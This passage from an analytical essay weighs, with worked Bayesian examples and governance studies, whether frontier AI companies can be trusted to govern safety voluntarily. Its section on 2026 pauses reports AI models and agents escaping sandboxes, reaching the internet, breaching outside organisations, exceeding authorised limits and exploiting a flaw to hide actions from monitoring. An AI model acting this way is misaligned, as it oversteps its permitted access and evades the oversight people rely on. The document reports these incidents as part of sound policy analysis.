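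The calculation also includes only evidence against the company. Oppy points out that it is uninteresting to learn that a claim is probable given carefully selected evidence, and exapologist similarly warns against leaving out contrary facts. In OpenAI's favour, the company completed the tests on GPT-4o and published the results, about 16 of Kokotajlo's 30 colleagues still worked there in August 2024, and OpenAI released most of its former staff from their promises of silence. If this record is one and a half times as probable for a company that kept its priorities as for one that did not, the calculated probability falls from 73 to 64 percent.

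OpenAI's defenders can double count as well. The company apologized, changed its exit paperwork and released former staff from their non-disparagement agreements, all within a week of Piper's first article, so these steps count as one piece of good conduct, not three.

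## What one company can show about an industry

A reader could be certain that OpenAI neglected safety and still be unsure whether Anthropic, Google or Meta did. Even in an industry where most companies govern themselves well, a few will fail for reasons specific to them. One company's failure is therefore weak evidence about frontier developers in general.

### Why more reports about OpenAI stop helping

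Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer like OpenAI has an 80 percent chance of failing to govern itself if the industry claim is true and a 40 percent chance if it is false. Proof that OpenAI failed would then have a likelihood ratio of 2 (0.8 ÷ 0.4) in favour of the industry claim. Someone who had thought the claim 50 percent likely would now think it 67 percent likely. More reports about OpenAI could not raise that probability, because they can at most prove that OpenAI failed.

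Evidence that OpenAI failed supports the industry claim less strongly if it falls short of proof. If the evidence is *r* times as probable when OpenAI failed as when it did not, its likelihood ratio for the industry claim is (0.8*r* + 0.2) ÷ (0.4*r* + 0.6). The numerator assumes the claim is true, so OpenAI has an 80 percent chance of failing and a 20 percent chance of succeeding. The denominator assumes the claim is false, which changes those chances to 40 and 60 percent.

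| Likelihood ratio for OpenAI's failure | Likelihood ratio for the industry claim | Probability of the industry claim, starting from 50 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.44 | 59 percent |
| 10.8 | 1.80 | 64 percent |
| 243 | 1.99 | 67 percent |
| Proof | 2 | 67 percent |

The ratio of 10.8 is the earlier guess for the four separate pieces of evidence against OpenAI, while five fully independent reports would give 243. Using 243 instead of 10.8 raised the probability of the company claim from 73 to 98 percent. It changes the probability of the industry claim by only about two percentage points, so double counting hardly matters here.

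Nobody disputes that OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023 and could not make the dismissal last. If this is the failure critics mean, it was all but proved that month, and no later document about Altman's conduct could make it more certain.

The calculation assumes that reports about OpenAI are evidence about the industry only because they show that OpenAI failed. This is reasonable for most of the reports, since someone who already knows that OpenAI failed learns nothing about Google from another of Sutskever's screenshots. But the assumption is wrong when a report shows why OpenAI failed and the same cause is present at other companies. The limit also depends on the 40 percent figure, which is too high if OpenAI was better protected than its competitors.

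### OpenAI as the best case

Toner and McCauley thought OpenAI was better protected. They wrote that "if any company could have successfully governed itself", it would have been OpenAI (quoted in Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). If they were right, OpenAI would rarely fail in an industry where self-governance generally works. Lowering that chance of failure from 40 to 20 percent doubles the limit to 4 (0.8 ÷ 0.2), which takes a reader from 50 to 80 percent.

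This is the logic of the most-likely case, which the political scientist Harry Eckstein set out in 1975. Levy (2008), in *Case Studies*, calls it the inverse Sinatra inference, "if I cannot make it there, I cannot make it anywhere". His example is Graham Allison's study of the Cuban missile crisis. Allison treated the crisis as the kind of event in which a government should behave most like a single rational decision-maker. The failure of many of that theory's predictions would have been unsurprising in a study of budgeting, but their failure in the missile crisis made theories about organisational routines and bargaining among officials more credible.

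A theory loses much more credibility by failing its easiest test than it gains by passing. If voluntary governance had succeeded at OpenAI, outsiders would therefore have learned little about whether it would work at less protected companies.

Levy thinks such a test works only if the theory makes fairly precise predictions, the measurements are accurate and the researcher specifies in advance what would count against the theory. OpenAI's case meets all three conditions poorly. The idea that voluntary governance works makes no precise predictions, and outsiders still cannot measure the compute shortage. Toner and McCauley published their ranking only after OpenAI had, in their view, failed. They had joined the board hoping that it could become a blueprint for others, so the ranking was not pure hindsight, but a researcher would normally want it in writing beforehand. Hertog similarly complains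 that the older literature on case studies gave relatively vague grounds for labelling a case "most likely".

If OpenAI had unusually good safeguards, it should have been less likely to fail in a badly governed industry too, so the 80 percent figure should also be lower. If it falls to 60 percent, the limit is 3, or 75 percent. If it falls to 40 percent, both figures have halved, so the limit returns to 2 and the best-case argument gains nothing.

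The best-case argument works only if good safeguards make a large difference in an industry where self-governance generally succeeds and little difference in one where it doesn't. This would be true if commercial pressure could defeat nearly any safeguard, as Toner and McCauley believed. But their argument then depends on commercial pressure having this effect across the industry, so it cannot replace evidence of that effect.

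### Protected from whom?

OpenAI's formal protections against investors were unusual but not absurd. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, companies under nonprofit control are rare in the United States but more common in many European countries, and the limited research on them has found that they are relatively profitable and seem socially valuable.

However, nobody had tested OpenAI's governance structure under pressure. "It turns out that they couldn't fire him, and that was bad," the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord says in *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*. A commentary from the business school IMD goes further, calling the structure "an earnest but futile attempt at corporate self-regulation". If it was always futile, OpenAI was the most elaborate case of self-regulation but not the best one.

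OpenAI was also vulnerable in two ways that a richer company might not have been. It ran its models on Microsoft's computers, and Altman once told an interviewer that its work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut it off. Its employees also held equity that was rising fast in value but was rarely possible to sell. A share sale that closed in February 2024 valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. When the board dismissed Altman, outside investors began to pull out of deals to buy employees' shares and considered valuing the company's equity at zero.

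Unlike OpenAI, Google owns its data centres, and its employees can sell their shares on the stock market. It has no charity above it to resist its investors, but a safety decision there is less likely to threaten the whole company within a weekend. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation in which a trust with no financial stake eventually appoints most of the directors. Which company was best placed to protect safety depends on whether the main threat is investors who vote, which OpenAI was well designed to resist, or staff and suppliers who can leave, which it was not.

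In *Drawing Contingent Generalizations from Case Studies*, Bennett takes a more modest approach to a failed most-likely case, narrowing the conditions under which people expect the theory to hold instead of rejecting it everywhere. For OpenAI, this means no longer assuming that protecting a board from investors is enough when a company pays its key people in equity and relies on an investor for compute. That description fits much of the industry, but not all of it.

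The best-case argument may matter less once the cause of the failure is known. Rohlfing reports that two other methodologists, Beach and Pedersen, think most-likely cases make no sense alongside process tracing, which means reconstructing step by step how an outcome came about. Whether or not they are right in general, a reader who knows what defeated OpenAI's board can look for the same cause at Anthropic without first ranking the two companies.

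### Staff and suppliers with a stake in profit

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* gives the most detailed account of a cause that other companies might share. It starts from a theory by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales about companies with many small shareholders. A bidder might offer to buy such a company and raise its profits by making it "dirty", for instance by letting it pollute. Shareholders might prefer a clean company, but each has so few votes that they feel no responsibility for the result and take the money. Directors who see this coming make the company dirty themselves to keep their jobs. Many also believe, wrongly in Hart and Zingales's view, that the law obliges them to maximise shareholder value. Hart and Zingales call the resulting loss of social purpose amoral drift.

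OpenAI did not fit the theory, because it was private and its investors could not replace the board. The Harvard chapter therefore proposes a different route to the same result:

1. An AI start-up needs scarce researchers and enormous amounts of compute, but has too little cash to pay for them and cannot easily borrow.
2. It pays partly in equity. Employees and suppliers who would otherwise prefer a stable company now gain if it takes profitable risks.
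3. These people and companies have more power than ordinary shareholders, because the start-up cannot operate without them. The chapter calls them "superstakeholders".
4. The founders have protected the board from shareholders but not from superstakeholders, so it has little choice but to give way when staff and suppliers act together.

The chapter also applies this to Anthropic, since Google and Amazon have invested heavily in the company and its employees hold equity too. The trust above Anthropic's board does not change that. Anthropic's legal advisers say that the company and large groups of its stockholders can sue the trustees, but stockholders are unlikely to sue over a policy that is unsafe but profitable. OpenAI's 2025 restructuring left the same pressure in place, and may have increased it by replacing capped returns with ordinary stock.

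This account of November 2023 is partly guesswork, and the chapter presents it as such. It fits the collapse of the share sales and the speed of the revolt. It explains less well why employees threatened to move to Microsoft, because they would have left behind the equity they were supposedly protecting. They may have thought the equity was about to become worthless, expected Microsoft to make up the loss, or wanted to keep working with Altman and one another. Sutskever, whose stake was worth billions, said he signed to save the company, which fits more than one motive. Nobody has published data on whether the employees with the most to lose were the quickest to sign.

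The account also explains some events better than others. Managers refused the superalignment team's requests for compute quarter by quarter, without any threat of mass resignation. A related pressure may still have influenced those refusals, since every developer that sells access to its models has to divide its chips between customers and research. The threat to vested equity is harder to explain this way, because Anthropic's exit agreements contained no such threat.

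### One chief executive's conduct

The competing explanation is that OpenAI's directors could not trust its chief executive. The Decoder (2024) reports that Toner and McCauley cited executives who spoke of "a toxic culture of lying". The Decoder's *OpenAI board refutes allegations against CEO Sam Altman by former board members* reduces their main criticism to Altman having the wrong personality for the job. The new board denied Toner and McCauley's claims.

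If this explanation is right, OpenAI's failure says little about its competitors. The earlier figures of 80 and 40 percent can be split by cause to show how much depends on it:

| Cause of OpenAI's failure | Chance if the industry claim is true | Chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the industry claim, starting from 50 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial pressure that other companies share | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 83 percent |
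| One chief executive's conduct | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 50 percent |
| Unknown | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 | 67 percent |

An untrustworthy chief executive can turn up in any industry, so the table shows the same probability of one in both columns. Commercial pressure strong enough to defeat a company's safeguards would be much more common if the industry claim were true. Evidence about the cause can therefore raise a reader's confidence in that claim above the 67 percent limit if it points to commercial pressure, or return it to 50 percent if it points to the chief executive.

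Critics who dwell on Altman's character weaken the broader case against voluntary governance in the industry, which many of them want to make. In *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth*, Marcus asks whether readers would want Altman to decide alone on releasing a model that could enable a massive cyberattack or bioweapon. He wants outside review of "this man's decisions". Investigating Altman's honesty does not strengthen the worry about one person deciding alone, because that worry would apply to any chief executive with the same power.

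Toner and McCauley gave both explanations, and the two are compatible. Altman's conduct was the directors' reason for dismissing him, and profit and dependence on Microsoft are reasons they could not make the dismissal last. His conduct might explain why OpenAI had a crisis when its rivals did not, but the outcome could still be a warning to them all.

Altman himself may also have affected the outcome. He had recruited many of the staff and investors trusted him, so a less popular chief executive might have left quietly. There has been no second dismissal at OpenAI to test this. But his popularity was not purely personal, because employees and investors had reason to value a leader who raised money and increased the share price. Other successful start-ups have such leaders.

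Commercial pressure, the shared cause, therefore looks somewhat more likely than the personal one to explain the board's defeat, while the evidence on the compute shortage is more evenly balanced. On the table's figures, a reader who gave commercial pressure a 70 percent chance of being the cause would move from 50 to 73 percent, which is a real gain but not enough to settle the question for the whole industry. That reader should also check whether the original 50 percent already reflected commercial pressure. Anyone who already distrusted AI companies because of their incentives would be counting that pressure twice if they treated it as a discovery about OpenAI.

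### Repairing self-regulation

One could also conclude from OpenAI's failure that self-regulation needs better design. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, argues that a board alone is not enough, because it depends on information from people the chief executive controls. OpenAI's leadership appointed the members of its Safety Advisory Group, who changed every year and had no protection from dismissal.

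His model is the independent government agency. The leaders of the US Federal Reserve serve staggered 14-year terms, a president can remove them only for cause, and the Fed pays for itself from interest on securities. This makes it harder for a president to overheat the economy before an election. Caputo would give safety teams similar protection:

- The board would have to approve appointments to the teams, and members could not be dismissed at will.
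- The teams would report directly to the board.
- A separate fund that did not depend on the company's growth would pay for their work.

Something like this might have helped the superalignment team, which had to ask managers for compute every quarter, but not the directors in November 2023, because staff and Microsoft could have walked away from any committee, however secure its members' jobs. Caputo accepts that institutions alone may not be enough, that the extra friction would slow companies down, and that American courts have been turning against independent agencies for similar reasons.

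Other proposals deal with equity. Companies could give employees more shares for meeting safety goals over, say, three years, and fewer for missing them. They could also raise money through bonds that need not be repaid if the company keeps to its social mission, or through cheap debt that turns into equity if the founders abandon it. Either kind of debt would let a company pay staff and suppliers in cash, and would make it expensive for the owners to drift from the mission.

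*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* describes these ideas and acknowledges their weaknesses. Safety is hard to measure, so whoever measures it controls people's pay, and a board that has itself drifted should not have that role. A danger may appear only decades after the shares have vested. Few investors want to buy bonds that pay less when the company behaves well. Researchers and investors who think the risks are exaggerated can go to a company with fewer conditions.

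Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, argues that even a board fully protected from investors might lose interest in its mission, and that no contract can specify in advance whom to hire or when to dismiss a chief executive. He proposes that AI companies disclose as much as listed companies do, including executive pay and major contracts, and that outsiders be given both the power and a financial reason to enforce the mission. He concedes that an instrument that gives them both may be impossible to design.

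Caputo, Tallarita and the Harvard chapter all conclude that governments will have to act anyway. They differ from Toner and McCauley mainly in arguing that better private safeguards are worth building in the meantime.

The reforms that best address OpenAI's weaknesses also take control away from the company. A company can usually abolish a protected safety team it has set up, but it cannot cancel a debt contract on its own. In August, Fortune (2026) published a proposal for independent verification of frontier models, similar to financial audits. According to the proposal, groups such as METR and Apollo Research already have much of the expertise, but there is no system that requires and rewards outside evaluation. Independent results might also let insurers price catastrophic risk, which they cannot easily do when only developers assess the models.

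Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body that the industry would fund but not govern. Ojha writes in *Please Look Up* that Hassabis modelled it partly on FINRA, the private regulator of American securities brokers. Developers would submit frontier models for testing before release, and passing might eventually become a condition of selling them in the United States. If it did, the testing would no longer be voluntary, and a company could not drop it when it became inconvenient.

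## How other companies kept their safety commitments

Further evidence about OpenAI can add little more support to the claim that the public cannot rely on frontier developers in general to govern safety voluntarily. Other companies' records are direct evidence on that claim, but critics had almost no such evidence in 2024. Since then, researchers have scored as many as sixteen companies against the same promises, and several developers have rewritten their promises, halted training or held back a model.

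### Sixteen companies and the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that signed the eight commitments of 2023. Seven signed in July 2023, eight in September, and Apple in 2024. The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders red-team its models. A company earned a point on a question if its own public documents, released by the end of 2024, showed that the answer was yes. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on about three-quarters, and the whole group settled the rest by discussion.

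OpenAI, the company at the centre of the critics' case, had the best score on the first major promises that leading AI companies made to a government. It earned 25 points out of 30, or 83.3 percent. Anthropic scored 80.0 percent, Google 76.7 and Microsoft 73.3. The average was 53.3 percent, and Apple came last with 13.3.

Either OpenAI was not the worst performer, or a score based on published documents doesn't reflect what the events of 2024 revealed. The second explanation is certainly at least partly right, because hardly any of those events could have lowered OpenAI's score. The White House commitments did not cover compute for alignment research, exit agreements or a board's power over its chief executive. Wang and colleagues also excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis, partly to treat all the companies alike, so the exit documents that Vox obtained and the anonymous accounts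 of the compute shortage could not count.

OpenAI earned a point for advancing AI safety research by writing the Preparedness Framework, although the scoring period included the month it closed the superalignment team. It earned another for limiting access to model weights because it had described AccessManager, an internal service that controls who can reach sensitive resources. William Saunders told the Senate that, for long periods, hundreds of engineers could have bypassed the company's access controls. Both accounts may be accurate, since he left in February 2024 and OpenAI may have fixed the problem. But someone who saw only the score would not learn about the weakness he described.

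OpenAI did lose the point for empowering its trust and safety teams, because the researchers found no relevant mention of such a team in its documents. Fourteen of the sixteen companies lost the same point. In most technology companies, "trust and safety" means the staff who deal with abuse of a product, so the lost point is weak evidence for the critics' complaint about the superalignment team.

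Some of the other scores are generous. The average for marking AI-generated sound and images was 92 percent, but half the companies made no models that produce either and earned most or all of the points by default. The average for protecting model weights was 23 percent, and it would fall to 17 percent if Palantir, which received full marks for not being a frontier developer, were given zero. However, a low security score may reflect sensible secrecy, since publishing every detail of a company's defences would help thieves.

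OpenAI's first place therefore does little to refute the claim that it was an unusually bad company, but it matters more to the claim about the industry as a whole. If OpenAI was unusually bad, its rivals must have behaved better while publishing less evidence of it. That is possible, but the study gives no reason to believe it.

The scores also don't show whether the commitments changed companies' behaviour. Every company earned the point for reporting what its models can do, but such reports also advertise the models. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making such commitments, explaining what they did for each one and whether they would have done it anyway.

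### Grades from an outside panel

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) draws on a wider range of evidence. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gave seven outside experts a file on each of nine companies. The files covered 37 indicators and included investigative journalism, test results, whistleblowing records and the companies' answers to a survey, all collected up to 3 June 2026. The experts graded each company on a scale from A+ (4.3 points) to F (zero).

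| Company | Score on the White House commitments | Overall grade from the panel | Governance and accountability | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80.0% | C+ (2.66) | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | 83.3% | C (2.28) | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 76.7% (Google) | C (2.01) | C- | D |
| Meta | 66.7% | D+ (1.32) | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | Did not sign | D- (0.88) | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | Did not sign | D- (0.87) | D- | F |
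| xAI | Did not sign | F (0.65) | F | F |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | F (0.47) | F | F |
| Mistral | Did not sign | F (0.33) | F | F |

OpenAI fell behind Anthropic on this broader evidence. The gap was widest in governance and accountability, which includes company structure and the treatment of whistleblowers, and is where one would expect the events of 2024 to hurt OpenAI. The published documents therefore probably made OpenAI look better than it was, though it still ranked second of nine companies.

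The panel found that other companies share some of OpenAI's weaknesses. OpenAI's leaders can still override its Safety Advisory Group, and the institute recommends removing that power. It is unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. Meta's written whistleblowing policy is reasonable, but the institute says the company undermines it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. Critics of OpenAI can therefore cite Meta when they argue that AI companies discourage insiders from speaking, though the institute does not accuse Meta of threatening anyone's vested equity.

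The grades should be read with caution. The institute cannot verify what companies tell it, and it admits that its focus on documented practices may undervalue safety culture, which Jan Leike complained about when he left OpenAI. Its indicators include whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a public statement on superintelligence in October 2025. A company that distrusts the institute or disagrees with the statement can lose marks for that alone. Four of the nine companies did not answer the survey, and three of those four received an F overall.

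NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that Mistral, which came last, objected that the framework does not suit the way it develops AI. Mistral makes open models, which anyone can download and modify. Its objection is fair for some of the indicators, because a developer cannot easily monitor or withdraw a model that other people run on their own computers. But the developer can still test the model before release and say which results would stop the release. If anything, this matters more for open models, because the developer cannot take them back.

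### The promise made in Seoul

In May 2024, the same month OpenAI closed its superalignment team, sixteen companies made new safety commitments at an AI summit in Seoul. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Mistral among the signatories. Four more companies joined later. Each company promised to publish a framework for dealing with severe risks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

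The framework had to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. Companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep a risk below its threshold, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

Outsiders can easily check whether a company has published a safety policy. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a research group that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with published policies in December 2025. That left eight of the twenty signatories without one, ten months after the deadline. IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi were among the original sixteen signatories but were not on METR's list.

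Most of those six do not train the most capable models, so the raw count overstates how many frontier developers failed. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) are closer to the frontier. In July 2026, more than two years after both had signed, the Future of Life Institute was still urging them to publish full frameworks. These are clearer breaches than anything critics have shown about OpenAI's compute pledge, because anyone can see that a document is missing without knowing a hidden total or schedule.

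xAI's case is less clear-cut. It had published something by early 2025, but METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of such documents, labelled it a draft. The Midas Project, the watchdog that later co-published *The OpenAI Files*, named xAI, Meta and Mistral among a majority of signatories that had fallen short. Its press release, which appears in Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), accuses them of failing "to live up to every component of the promise". Presumably this means that each failed on at least one part, not on all of them, and on such a strict test even a fairly conscientious company could fail.

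By November 2025 xAI had published a safety framework, and Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) listed it as substantially implemented, the same status as Anthropic's and better than OpenAI's "implementation in progress". But that status came from xAI's own survey answer. Eight months later the institute's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and no procedure linking a breach of its thresholds to a decision about release. xAI may have cut back its safety work in the meantime, or it may never have done what it reported, but either way its survey answer was a poor guide to how the framework worked.

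Google kept its promise to publish a framework, but outsiders could not establish how far it had put the framework into practice. In 2025 the institute listed the extent of implementation as unclear for both Google and Meta. The later finding about Google DeepMind's decision-making leaves the most important part of its compliance in doubt, because a threshold is of limited use unless someone has the authority to stop a release that crosses it.

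Companies that published a framework did not necessarily promise much in it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) compared all twelve documents with practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, using 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. Seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audits. Every company scored below 25 percent for defining how much risk it would accept, and most used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development.

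The researchers acknowledge that the scores are low partly because the industry is young, while airlines and nuclear operators had decades of accidents to learn from. A company may also do more than it writes down. However, a developer that adopted the best practices already found among its competitors would have scored 54 percent, so the companies could have promised far more without inventing new practices.

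The study measures how much the companies promised, not whether they kept those promises. A company can comply with a vague framework almost regardless of what it does. California's SB 53 now allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues say it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The law gives the frameworks some legal force, but companies may also respond by making them vaguer.

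### Dropping the pledge to pause

Anthropic had the most detailed framework and the best grades, so its decision to weaken a central promise matters more than another failure at xAI would. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company had pledged to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, and was easing its restrictions to avoid slowing its development.

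The argument for such a condition is reasonable. If the most careful developer stops alone, less careful ones carry on. The world might gain a short delay but lose the careful company's safety research and its influence on customers and governments. Someone who accepts this argument could think the new policy is better than the old one.

A company loses more by pausing in a close race than when it has a long lead. Anthropic's old pledge was valuable because it applied in a close race too. The new condition allows Anthropic to continue in that situation, which is where critics had said voluntary restraint would fail.

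According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, and some of the four companies cite what their competitors are doing. One of the institute's reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets the finding as a sign that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have built a durable replacement.

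Within days of each other in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Demis Hassabis said he would support a pause too. Each made a pause conditional on several well-resourced companies, in countries including the United States and China, stopping together on identical terms that outsiders could verify. None offered to stop first, and companies that each promise to stop if the others do can keep their promises without ever stopping. The proposals also did not specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

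These conditions are hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise, which made no exception for companies with close competitors. Because each company sets its own threshold, a signatory can avoid an outright breach by raising it, but that would defeat the purpose of choosing a threshold in advance.

Anthropic at least changed its policy in public, so people who rely on it can read the new version and adjust. OpenAI reinterpreted its compute pledge without openly withdrawing it. No public evidence shows that Anthropic has released a model that its old pledge would have stopped. Stuart Russell, one of the institute's reviewers, says in the index's online edition that companies are now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". The policy changes would permit some releases that the old rules forbade, but they do not show that anyone plans to release a model known to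 be unsafe.

The change is still better evidence for the industry claim than most of what happened at OpenAI, which a distrusted chief executive could explain. Anthropic has different leaders and a different governance structure, and its staff were not in revolt. The new condition also refers directly to competitors, so critics can point to the same commercial pressure at a second company.

### The pauses and restrictions of 2026

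Developers also restrained themselves in 2026, sometimes at real cost. In April, Anthropic gave its Mythos model to only a handful of trusted organisations because the model could expose security flaws, according to an agency report carried by NDTV. The model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, including some in nearly every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic restricted it before any known disaster, although selling it widely would have been profitable.

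In June, the US government took over part of that decision. Anthropic released a safeguarded successor, Fable 5, to the public, and within days the Commerce Department ordered its suspension on national security grounds, according to the Future of Life Institute. NDTV describes the order as a ban on giving Mythos to foreigners and says the government lifted it on 30 June. The suspension was the government's decision, so it should be counted separately from Anthropic's own restraint in April.

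OpenAI paused training twice, both times after an incident. On 18 August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. That same summer, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models.

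The second pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During it, OpenAI cut the training environment off from the internet, then had teams of its own AI agents try to break out. Some escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws they had exploited and resumed training on 1 October. It said it had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet undetected by its monitors.

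These were real interruptions, and OpenAI's 23 October post, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, gives outsiders far more detail than they ever had about the superalignment team's compute. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web relies on, and OpenAI's disclosure led to a public record of it. If OpenAI had cared only about appearances, it could have resumed sooner and published less.

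Still, stopping after a break-in is weak evidence of restraint, because further escapes could have brought lawsuits, lost customers and new laws, which even a developer indifferent to public safety would want to avoid. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful company would pause after such an incident 95 percent of the time and a careless one 80 percent. A pause then favours the view that the company is careful by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2. If the careful company would restrict a dangerous model before anyone came to harm 40 percent of the time and the careless one 10 percent, the ratio for that restriction is 4. On these figures, the decision to restrict Mythos is much better evidence for voluntary governance than either training pause.

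Anthropic's pause resembles OpenAI's. In July it disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured evaluations. In a 31 August post, it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra may be the most impressive case. Reuters, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, wrote in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the model, which it had planned to release publicly in October, after internal safety tests found that it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. The hurried testing of GPT-4o had left open whether OpenAI's managers would act on a bad result, and this time they apparently did. The decision followed two months of embarrassing incidents, with regulators and the press watching, so OpenAI may have been more willing to listen to its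 testers than a year earlier. Still, the tests served their purpose by stopping the release before the public could use the model.

In all these cases except the government's order, the company that stopped also decided when it was safe to start again. Outsiders could only partly check that decision. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that on 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, described several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, which they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. OpenAI has also informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents,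 so the problem was much wider than the incident that made the news.

The pauses show that developers can stop when they want to, and sometimes do so without a legal order. They don't show that a developer would stop for long, or would stop when a competitor was about to overtake it and no incident had yet occurred. Anthropic's new policy no longer requires a pause in that second case.

### Separate companies with shared pressures

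Four companies weakened their pledges to pause, and each had reason to expect that the others would not pause. When one company makes its pledge depend on what its rivals do, the rivals' pledges become harder to keep. Stelling and colleagues found that several frameworks already measured risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could lower standards across companies.

Investments, former staff and an industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, also connect the leading developers. The forum's six members had the six highest scores on the White House commitments, averaging 74 percent, against 41 percent for the other ten companies. The forum publishes technical reports partly to help its members meet voluntary commitments, so shared advice may explain some of their high scores. Companies with more resources may also have been more likely to join.

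If the four companies weakened their pledges independently, and each change had a likelihood ratio of 2 for the industry claim, the combined ratio would be 16. A reader who began with 50 percent confidence in the claim would end at 94 percent. If three of the companies followed the first, the ratio would stay at 2 and the reader would reach only 67 percent. A ratio of 1.2 for each later change is a guess between those extremes. It gives a combined ratio of about 3.5, which would bring the reader to 78 percent.

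That discount should not be too large. If the companies copied one another's wording out of habit, we would learn little from it, because companies in a well-governed industry might do the same. But if they weakened their pledges because they feared losing a race, they were responding to the pressure that the industry claim describes. The competitor conditions make the second explanation more likely, at least for some of the four companies.

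Dependence among the companies also makes it more likely that they will all abandon a safeguard together. Suppose each of four developers has a 30 percent chance of abandoning an important safeguard in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that all four abandon it is less than 1 percent. If they always move together, it is 30 percent. The more closely the companies follow one another, the less their shared retreat proves about each of them, and the less the public can count on one to keep a safeguard when the others drop it.

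Good practices can spread by the same route, as when Altman promised to match Anthropic's pledge on access for independent evaluators.

Mistral, xAI and the Chinese developers are more independent cases, with different investors and, for several of them, different governments. They also have the lowest grades, so it is hard to blame the industry's poor record on a small circle of companies that copied OpenAI. Yet companies differ widely. Anthropic's overall score from the panel was four times xAI's, and its framework scored more than four times Cohere's. Developers facing the same competition have made quite different choices about safety, so commercial pressure constrains them less than the most pessimistic critics suggest. Still, none has done enough to earn an overall grade above C+.
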